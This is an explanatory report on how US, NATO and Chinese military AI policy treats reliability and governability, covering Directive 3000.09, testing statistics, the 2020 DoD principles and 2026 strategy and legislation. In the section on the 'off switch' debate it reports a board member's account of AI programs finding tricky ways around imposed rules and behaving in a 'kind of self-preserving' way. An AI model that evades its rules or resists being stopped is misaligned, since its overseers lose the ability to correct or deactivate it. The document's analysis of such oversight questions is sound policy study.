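# Reliability and governability in the military AI principles of the US, NATO and China

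## What do armed forces mean by reliable and controllable AI?

Military artificial intelligence is software that finds targets in sensor images, steers drones and missiles, sorts intelligence or proposes plans to commanders. Its most disputed use is the autonomous weapon system, which US policy defines as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department, NATO and the Chinese military are very different bodies, but all three have declared in similar words that their AI must work as intended and stay under control.

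The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, runs the US armed services under civilian leadership. It buys and tests weapons and issues directives that its own forces must obey. NATO has no comparable power. It is an alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America that keep their own forces and write their own rules, and it has almost no equipment apart from a few jointly owned aircraft. Britain, for example, requires AI that is "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", according to *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a guidance card on British defence AI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party rather than the Chinese state. The Party commands it through the Central Military Commission, and Party committees and political commissars share authority with unit commanders. A call for "controllable"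 weapons therefore has a political meaning in China that it mostly lacks in the US and NATO.

### The basic terms

Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The wording comes from an international engineering standard, and the US standards institute NIST uses it in its guidance on managing AI risk, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). *A Common Language for Responsible AI* (2022), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a military example. Suppose an algorithm recognizes mobile missile carriers correctly 99.99 percent of the time. It is reliable if that figure holds month after month, but not if the figure falls to 98 percent and the algorithm mistakes a missile carrier for something like a passenger bus the other 2 percent of the time.

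Her example involves a missed target. The opposite error, mistaking a bus for a missile carrier, could lead to what US policy calls an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. For a weapon, these are very different errors, and a single percentage can hide which one the system makes.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when circumstances change. An algorithm trained on vehicles in woodland camouflage may be reliable in the woods but perform far worse in a desert. Probasco complained that the word was missing from the Defense Department's guidance, an odd omission given that opponents will look for weaknesses. The Department has since partly filled this gap with its directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which asks for systems "sufficiently robust" to keep failures rare and limit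 their consequences.

Governability, a principle of both the United States and NATO, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. For example, if an uncrewed patrol boat starts following a trawler instead of a warship, governability requires both that the watch officer notices and that the stop command works.

Militaries find out whether an AI system is reliable and controllable through test and evaluation. To test an algorithm that identifies missile carriers, for example, a military drives real carriers, buses and inflatable decoys across a range, counts the algorithm's errors and works out what caused them.

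The number of failures counted depends on how testers define failure, and the Defense Department defines it broadly. Under the Department's directive, a system has failed if it loses its intended function for any reason, including faulty code, a confused operator, jamming, decoys or enemy tampering with the supply chain. The Department also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon cannot meet the standard by never firing.

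A system can be reliable without being governable, and vice versa. A homing missile with no data link may hit the target it locked on to nearly every time, but nobody can call it back after launch. A small drone with an excellent data link and a poor recognition algorithm has the reverse problem. Its pilot can land it within seconds, and will often have to because the algorithm misidentifies objects.

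Reliability and governability sometimes conflict. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Russia in February 2025 deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can operate where jamming has cut off radio control and can reportedly choose and strike targets by itself. This makes it more reliable under jamming, but an operator would need the radio link to stop it. A drone that aborts whenever it loses the link stays governable, but an enemy can easily defeat it by jamming.

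### A proposal to share NIST's vocabulary

Probasco's example was part of a larger proposal to replace much of the Defense Department's AI vocabulary with NIST's. The Department has had five AI principles since 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. She would keep "responsible" and "traceable" because they reflect military command and training in a way that no civilian term does. She would change "reliable" to "reliability", "equitable" to "managing bias", and "governable" to "safe". The Department would adopt six more of NIST's terms, including accuracy and robustness.

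The US Department of Defense's principle on reliable AI puts safety, security and effectiveness under one word, although engineers have to check each of them differently. They test a missile's effectiveness by checking whether it hits its target, its security by checking whether a hacker can get into it, and its safety by checking what it does after losing communications. The principle also leaves out consistency over time, which is the core of the engineering definition of reliability.

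Replacing "governable" with "safe" seems a worse substitution, at least for weapons. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment, but weapons are designed to endanger those things. NIST also lists the ability to shut a system down as one of several practical approaches to safety, so the substitution would turn governability from a principle into a technique for achieving safety.

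The Department did not make the change in its next major text, the January 2023 directive, which reprints all five principles, including "governable". NIST would also be an awkward source for a fixed definition, because its glossary of AI terms is explicitly meant to make people aware of the several meanings in use, and the institute is now revising its framework. The problem that Probasco wanted to solve remains. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, warned that the Department's coordinating council on responsible AI could lapse again. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, a lapse would make it harder to settle problems such as inconsistent interpretations of the Department's guidance.

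### Control by whom?

"Controllable" is harder to interpret than "reliable" because it leaves out who does the controlling. It is the usual English translation of the Chinese term *kekong*, but Americans use it too. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". The word could refer to three different kinds of control, and the American debate of 2026 has involved all of them.

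Operator control is the ability of the people using a system to direct, correct or stop it. It depends on military choices as much as on engineering. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission with a human only supervising. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still had to approve or abort each attack. Militaries can also choose to give operators less control. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the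 passage is about future systems, but they describe different amounts of operator control.

Leadership control is the assurance that a system acts only on the authority of the commanders and political leaders above its operators. In the White House's June *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, Trump asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A drone crew that can start, redirect and stop its aircraft at will has complete operator control. But if the crew attacks across a border without orders, the leadership has lost control of the weapon, even though it did exactly what the crew told it to do. A launcher that fires only on a code from headquarters gives the leadership firm control and leaves the crew little discretion. In the PLA, leadership control includes the authority of the Party.

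Supply control is the assurance that no foreign state or company can disable or alter a system. An operator who can stop a weapon at any time may still lose the use of it if its maker withholds a software licence. In his memorandum, Trump promises a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", as quoted in NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. He also orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Four months earlier, the Pentagon had fallen out with the AI company Anthropic over issues that included the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Although a usage limit in a contract cannot switch a weapon off, it gives a company some say over what the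 weapon may do, which the administration evidently finds intolerable.

*Kekong* can also carry any of these meanings. Two governments could therefore both commit to "controllable" military AI when one means that a soldier can abort the system's action and the other means that the system doesn't depend on imported chips.

### What it costs to prove reliability

Reliability has an advantage over control, in that testers can put a number on it. The number is expensive.

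Suppose a military wants to show that a weapon works at least 99 percent of the time. Call the true success rate *R*. If the trials are independent of one another, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. A clean run is good evidence only if a system below the required standard would probably have failed somewhere along the way. Testers who want 95 percent confidence therefore need a run so long that a system at the borderline would complete it no more than 5 percent of the time:

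*R*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

For *R* = 0.99 the answer is 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. For *R* = 0.999 they need 2,995. Each additional nine in *R* multiplies the number of trials by about ten. The figures in the last column below are illustrative and based on each trial using up a munition that costs $100,000.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Munitions used |
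|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | $2.9 million |
| 99% | 299 | $29.9 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about $300 million |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about $3 billion |

The bottom row shows the success rate in Probasco's missile-carrier example. Testers can quickly run a photo-sorting algorithm on 30,000 stored photographs, but they can't run 30,000 live missile trials as quickly. They therefore rely on simulation, and the results depend on how accurate the simulator is.

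Even a weapon that meets the 99 percent standard will also usually fail the test. If its true success rate is exactly 99 percent, it will get through 299 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty, and one failure raises the number of trials required to 473. To have a nine-in-ten chance of passing the 299-trial test, a weapon must fail no more than about once in 2,800 attempts, so the manufacturer must build one far more reliable than the 99 percent it hopes to prove.

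How reliable a system must be is a matter of judgement. The British standard is "suitably reliable", and *Principles into Practice*, another card in the same series, ties the threshold to the needs of the mission and the consequences of failure. An error rate that is acceptable in a program that sorts spare parts would be unacceptable in a weapon.

These figures hold only for conditions like those of the trials. If the 299 runs took place in daylight on a dry range, they don't show how the weapon performs in snow. A military that wants the same assurance separately for day and night, with and without jamming, needs four sets of trials, or 1,196 runs. In war, an opponent picks the conditions, whereas even this larger set of trials assumes they occur at random. Once the enemy finds a decoy that fools the weapon, it will use that decoy every time, and a failure rate of 1 percent on the range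 could become 50 percent at the front.

Software updates create another problem, because trials are evidence about only the version tested. A retrained algorithm may be better at recognizing buses and worse at recognizing tanks, and testers could not tell from the old results. Either they run the trials again or somebody argues that the change does not matter. US policy allows both. The Department of Defense directive calls for further testing of changes, to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. In October 2026 the Department told the armed services not to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an announcement printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. That is sensible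 for cosmetic changes, such as repainting a launcher, but with retrained software it is much harder to know before testing whether a change is material.

American and Chinese generals presumably both want weapons that hit their intended targets and nothing else. But they share an interest in reliability only if each state also gains when the other's weapons are reliable, which is much less obvious. A state is worse off when a missile aimed at it is accurate, though both states could be worse off if one's drone sinks a ship by mistake during a tense week. This leaves open whether the two states have a shared interest in reliable weapons, and whether they could agree on anything because of it.

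## What must an autonomous weapon pass before the United States fields it?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires an autonomous weapon to go through realistic tests and a legal review. Unless the weapon belongs to one of a few exempted classes, three senior officials must also approve it, once before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does.

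### Who selects the target?

The scrutiny a weapon gets depends mainly on whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. Under the Department of Defense's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, even if an operator is watching and can override it. For example, a missile that steers itself into a tank a soldier has picked out on a screen is semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if the soldier sent it to find and hit any tank within ten kilometres, because a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group.

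A "particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a target group that an operator can select for a semi-autonomous weapon, but formations break up. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then seek out and attack the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. This matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews.

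Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and these count as semi-autonomous too. Their crews are supposed to fire them at a time and place where the seeker will probably find only the targets the crew has chosen. The classification therefore depends partly on tactics, because the same missile fired into a strait full of merchant ships would in effect select its own target.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion seems to cover software that only proposes targets to a human staff, such as the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to analyze intelligence and evaluate targets. After a missile hit a school in Iran in 2026, the technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that outdated information had led Maven to target it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense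 bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If Baker is right, the missile may have worked perfectly, and testing under the directive would not have prevented the strike.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a person approves each attack. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by deciding where the weapon will search, for how long and for what, knowing how it tends to behave. After launch, the weapon may find and strike its targets without further human approval.

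The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the wording in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. This is reasonable, since the crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to react, and a gun that waited for approval of each shot would be useless. A drone looking for trucks near a town may call for more human judgment. But this flexibility also makes it very hard for a weapon to fail the standard.

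The directive neither authorizes nor bans offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but leaves the decision on each one to the senior officials. Somebody has to launch the weapon, but the directive allows weapons that nobody supervises afterwards. News reports often make it sound stricter than this. Small Wars Journal, for example, reported that a Senate amendment writing the directive into law would block "the elimination of human involvement" in the chain of steps that leads to a strike. Just Security is closer in saying that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

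### Tests, limits and controls

Under the testing rules, developers check the hardware and software, then try the whole weapon in realistic conditions. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". To test an anti-tank drone, for example, an opposing team would have to hide tanks under netting, jam the drone, set out decoys and change its tactics once the drone had learned to cope with them.

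Testers must also attack the weapon's software as a hacker would, and look for behaviour that nobody designed. For example, drones that each avoid collisions well might block one another's path to the target when they fly as a swarm. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data, because an enemy may discover during a war that something as simple as a painted sheet of plywood fools the weapon.

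The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Officials decide for each weapon whether a given level of reliability, such as 99 percent, is enough. Testing must meet a standard that fits the likely consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference, and one of the Department's under secretaries oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

A weapon must also complete each attack within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search one valley for missile launchers for 40 minutes. When the time is up, the drone may not keep searching or move to the next valley without further input from the operator. If jamming has cut its radio link, it cannot get that input and must break off.

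However, the directive does not require a drone to stop just because it is jammed. The drone may keep searching for targets without a link to its operator, as long as it can finish within its time and area limits. The directive would therefore not rule out a drone like Russia's V2U merely because nobody can reach it in flight. The limits also do not prevent a drone from misidentifying its target. It could mistakenly destroy a bus after 20 minutes in the right valley and still be within both limits.

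A trained operator must be able to understand the weapon's controls, which must show what the operator needs to do, what the weapon will do by itself and what state it is in. There must also be clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive incorporates the Department's principle of governability, but it spells out a chance to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" only in its definition of operator-supervised weapons. Other autonomous weapons therefore may not need a stop button that works in flight, and could perhaps meet the principle by shutting themselves down.

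### The two senior reviews

The first review comes before formal development, which starts at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. The second comes before fielding, which includes sending a prototype into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. All three officials at each review must approve, and a working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises them.

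| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes both | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes |
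| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

The empty cells are odd because the limits on time and area still apply to the finished weapon as general policy, yet the list for the second review does not require officials to confirm that the weapon stays within them. The wording on reliability is also loose. Tests must "assess" reliability, whereas they must have "demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough. A careful reviewer would presumably ask about the failure rate anyway.

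An upgraded weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. If a weapon's makers retrain its software every month, how often it needs new reviews depends on what counts as a substantial difference.

Four kinds of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews: semi-autonomous weapons; operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks; operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels; and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The exempt defensive weapons may fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles. All exempt weapons must still satisfy the rules on testing, human judgment and law. An autonomous weapon meant to use lethal force against people needs both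 reviews, but the directive does not ban it.

An operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones over an air base would usually belong to an exempted class. Its approval would depend on lower-level reviews, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to speed up on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials can give interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. These rules are understandable for a base under attack, but they make refusing a request more trouble than approving it.

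The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any one of the four officials who conduct them. The paragraph on waivers sets no expiry date for them. The general duties to test the weapon and to design it to allow human judgment still apply.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2023 reissue tightened some rules and loosened others. The 2012 version limited only the duration of an attack, while the 2023 version also limits the area. It also added the AI principles, the working group and the test of whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. It loosened the rules by adding the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

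In 2012 the Department wrote that its measures would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. Since 2023 the measures need only provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. This is a lower standard but a more realistic one, because no finite number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will perform the next time it is fired.

The new version also broadens the waiver, letting officials waive everything on the reviewers' lists, including the legal review, which the old version excluded. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the armed services must separately get a legal review of every weapon, under a part of the directive that the waiver does not cover. The old text also used "and" in its list of the three officials who "may request" a waiver, and the new text uses "or". If the Department meant the "and" literally, all three officials previously had to make the request.

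The 2023 version also dropped a 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be designed not to start choosing new targets when communications fail. Instead, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior approval only if they have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously. A drone built to pick its own targets under jamming would therefore still need that approval. But the new wording depends on what the designers intend, and no longer gives engineers a plain design rule they can test.

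The Department also removed "human" from phrases such as "human operator", but this deletion matters less because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

### Safeguard or fast track?

The directive's drafters defend it as a working safety process. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers it inadequate, and the arms-control analyst Michael Klare sees it as a way to field such weapons faster.

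The senior reviews support the drafters' view, because they come on top of the ordinary rules for buying weapons and add two points at which a weapon can be rejected, the first before formal development. The extra exemption, the easier waiver and the flow chart that helps developers work out whether they need a review fit Klare's reading. The two readings are compatible, because a company that knows in advance what the reviewers will check can design for it, and may end up with a weapon that is both safer and quicker to approve.

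Human Rights Watch's position is harder to answer because the directive doesn't define appropriate judgment, set a maximum failure rate or rule out any kind of autonomous weapon. The people who apply the standard also belong to the department that wants the weapons. Whether the process works therefore depends heavily on who holds those few offices and whether they carry out the reviews.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the overdue update

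The directive governs which weapons American forces may have. A separate document, the joint targeting doctrine, sets out how they decide what to strike. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine's chapter on the future warns that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But other parts warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and hold commanders responsible for what their forces strike. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them.

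The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision came out of a multi-year process. The Pentagon official who promised a human in the loop also said that the Department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That describes present practice, which the directive would allow the Department to change. The statement is also true only if "AI technologies" is read narrowly, since the automatic missile defences that the directive exempts do select and strike targets by themselves. The doctrine cannot put any new weapon into service, but it matters because it tells officers to expect such weapons.

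A new version of the directive could matter more. President Trump ordered one in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September, with a further review every year. The Department appears to have published nothing by November, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without making it public, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

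The order gives few clues about what the update will contain. Its phrase about respecting the chain of command suggests leadership control. But Trump also wants the update to follow the memorandum's general policy that AI should be controllable, which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. If applied literally to weapons, that definition would be stricter than the present directive, because nobody can monitor a drone that searches for targets without a radio link.

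Just Security's analysis argues for modest changes, asking the Department to settle how narrow a specific target group must be and how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. It also notes that autonomy may in future lie less in individual weapons than in the network connecting them, which would be hard to address in a directive about weapon systems.

### The Senate's attempt to write the rules into law

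The Defense Department can rewrite or waive its own directive without asking Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the rules harder to change by including them in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also supported the technology, urging the Department to "maximize uses" of it.

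The draft goes further than the directive on operator control. Weapons would have to let humans supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. A drone with no data link probably could not comply. The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

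The draft would keep the word "appropriate". It prohibits lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) makes the word slightly more specific by sorting weapons according to the risk to human life or safety if they fail to act as designed. Level 1 weapons would pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons would pose a moderate to high risk.

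The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9, but the bill then stalled. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 17 November, reports that a motion to open debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July because it received 50 votes to 46 and needed 60. The House passed its own defence bill eight days later, and committee staff from both chambers were still negotiating a compromise in November. It is not yet clear whether the provisions on autonomous weapons will survive. If Congress does not pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

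## What do the US military's AI principles require?

The Defense Department's five AI principles, adopted in February 2020, cover all military AI, from payroll programs to drones, while the directive on autonomous weapons covers only a small part of it. Each principle is one sentence long. They don't list tests that a system must pass or officials who must sign off on it.

According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, "responsible" means personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. "Equitable" means the Department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. "Traceable" means the relevant staff understand how a system works and auditors can examine its methods, data sources and design documents. The other two principles, "reliable" and "governable",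 deal most directly with how the system itself behaves.

### What "reliable" requires

The reliability principle first calls for every AI system to have "explicit, well-defined uses", so the military must write down what a system is for before testing it. If an algorithm's defined use is to find bomb craters on runways in satellite photographs, an air force that also wants it to count parked bombers must define that second use and test the algorithm for it too.

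The system's safety, security and effectiveness must then be "subject to testing and assurance". Assurance is the argument, built from test results and other evidence, that a system is good enough for its job. The principle requires tests but no particular result, so a system that fails 10 percent of the time could satisfy it if the Department has measured the failures and accepts them. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts that advised the Department, wrote the first draft of the principles. Its supporting paper, *AI Principles*, ties the amount of assurance to what is at stake, so a system may need none if it puts nobody's life, well-being or property at risk.

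Testing has to cover only "those defined uses", so the runway algorithm needs no tests in snow if its defined use excludes snow. This is sensible, since nobody can test a system for everything, but it also means officials can easily make a system count as reliable by narrowing its defined uses. In a war, soldiers will probably use the algorithm in whatever weather they have.

Finally, testing must continue across a system's "entire life cycles", until the Department retires it. The Board acknowledged that this is hard. Software that keeps learning in service changes after it passes its tests, so some of the checking would have to happen on board while it runs. When several AI systems use one another's outputs, the Board thought adequate testing "may in fact be impossible", because testers cannot try or simulate every situation that might arise.

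The Department made two small but important edits to the Board's draft of this principle. It replaced "robustness", the word Probasco later found missing, with "effectiveness". It also tied testing to a system's "uses" rather than its "domain of use", a phrase that suggests the surroundings as well as the task. For example, "finding craters" is a use, while "finding craters on desert runways by day" is closer to a domain of use and gives testers much more information.

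### What "governable" requires

The adopted principle requires AI to fulfil its intended functions and be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". It must also be possible to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle does not define either verb, but disengaging presumably means breaking off an action, and deactivating means switching the system off. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat would disengage if it stopped chasing a trawler and waited for orders, and deactivate if it shut down its engine and computers.

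The duty to be able to stop a system applies only to *unintended* behaviour. If a ceasefire begins while a drone is flying towards a lawful target, the drone is still doing what its designers and operator intended, so the governability principle, read literally, does not require that anyone be able to call it back.

The Board argued mainly about the wording of this principle when it met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'". The computer scientist Danny Hillis wanted a reliable off switch that a human or an automatic mechanism could trigger. In his experience, AI programs found "very tricky ways around the rules" he tried to impose, and some of this behaviour was "kind of self-preserving" (Federal News Network, *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’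 to keep rogue AI in check*). He also "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there", another member told Breaking Defense (2019). The Board amended the text and approved it unanimously.

The Department then took the amendment out again. The first row below comes from the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*.

| Version | Who or what stops the system | Behaviour that calls for a stop |
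|---|---|---|
| Draft before the meeting | Not stated | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Board's recommendation, October 2019 | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Adopted principle, February 2020 | Not stated | "unintended behavior" |

The Board's recommendation therefore did name both automated disengagement and escalatory behaviour, and the Department dropped both.

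The Board's version never required a human to operate the switch, because it said "human or automated", so dropping those words removed no such requirement. Michael McQuade, who presented the principles at the meeting, told Breaking Defense that the language was neutral on whether a human, an ordinary program or another AI controlled the switch. It could even be mechanical, like the gear on early fighter planes that stopped the machine guns whenever a propeller blade was in the way. But the Board's wording at least made designers think about which kind of switch they were building, while the adopted text requires only that there be one. As General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, put it in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" the system.

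Dropping "escalatory" also leaves the principle's scope unchanged, since unintended escalation is still unintended behaviour, but it removes a useful warning to testers. An uncrewed boat that comes within 50 metres of a Chinese destroyer instead of the planned 500 has damaged nothing, and a tester looking for damage could easily miss the problem. The Board also recommended research into how AI might cause escalation and into "opportunities for positive-sum commitments between nations", meaning commitments that would benefit both sides.

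Neither version demands a complete off switch for every system. The Board explained in a footnote that the Department already has weapons without AI that it cannot switch off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". This is consistent, but a system that picks its own targets can in effect change where it will strike, which a shell in flight cannot do. The Board itself admitted that worries about AI learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable".

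### Six tenets and 64 lines of effort

Each principle is one sentence long, too short to tell a program manager how to apply it. On 26 May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a memorandum that reaffirmed the principles and added six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out (Department of Defense, 2021). The tenets cover oversight, soldiers' trust in the AI they use, the purchase and upkeep of AI products, written requirements for new equipment, cooperation with allies and industry, and staff training.

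These tenets describe jobs for an organization rather than properties of a machine. Reliability and governability come up mostly under the tenet on trust, where Hicks asked for a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence in its answers, and feedback from users. The tenet on requirements may matter more in practice, because contractors build what the requirements specify and have little reason to pay for an off switch that the requirements leave out.

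Hicks gave a working council 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to produce a detailed plan. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* appeared in June 2022, about eight months late. It splits the six tenets into 64 lines of effort, which are strands of work assigned to particular offices. These are easier to check than the principles, because an auditor can find out whether an office has written its assigned testing guidance but cannot easily establish whether the Department is "reliable".

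The principles are Department policy, not law. A memorandum from the secretary or deputy secretary is an order to the Department's staff, who answer to their superiors if they ignore it. It binds contractors only through the terms of their contracts. Citizens generally cannot enforce it in court, and a later secretary can replace it by signing a new one. The principles are somewhat more secure for weapons because the 2023 directive repeats them, but the Department can rewrite the directive too.

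### The January 2026 strategy

Hicks's successors have used this freedom. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that neither repeals nor mentions the five principles. It does redefine "responsible", which in 2020 referred to human judgment and accountability. Under a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", Hegseth used "responsible AI" to call for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the Department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memorandum, which could affect anything written under Hicks.

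A contract that allows "any lawful use" can coexist, if awkwardly, with the requirement for "explicit, well-defined uses". The contract sets what the supplier permits, and the Department can still define a narrower use for each system. But the supplier, which may know the model's weaknesses best, no longer has a say in those limits.

Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. In that sense, imperfect alignment is a main source of the unintended behaviour that governability is meant to catch. Hegseth offered no evidence that moving too slowly is the greater risk, and that seems unlikely to be true for every system. Delaying a program that drafts letters wastes time, and its mistakes do little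 harm, but with a program that proposes targets, both delay and mistakes can kill people. Somebody has to compare those risks case by case.

Hegseth also wanted to "eliminate blockers" in a list of areas that includes test and evaluation. This could mean removing obstacles to testing or treating tests as the obstacle, though the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning any that Congress has not put into law. These include the five principles, the tenets, the 64 lines of effort and the directive on autonomous weapons, although the directive has its own waiver procedure and the strategy does not specify which would prevail. The board could not waive the realistic testing that Congress requires for the largest weapons programmes.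 It also could not waive the Senate's proposed rules on autonomous weapons if they became law, which is one reason the stalled bill matters.

The strategy also requires suppliers to deliver their latest models to the Department within 30 days of public release, which leaves less than a month to test each new version before it arrives. Officials must report how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The strategy includes no measure of how often a system fails, although bad failures would presumably show up in the reports on missions.

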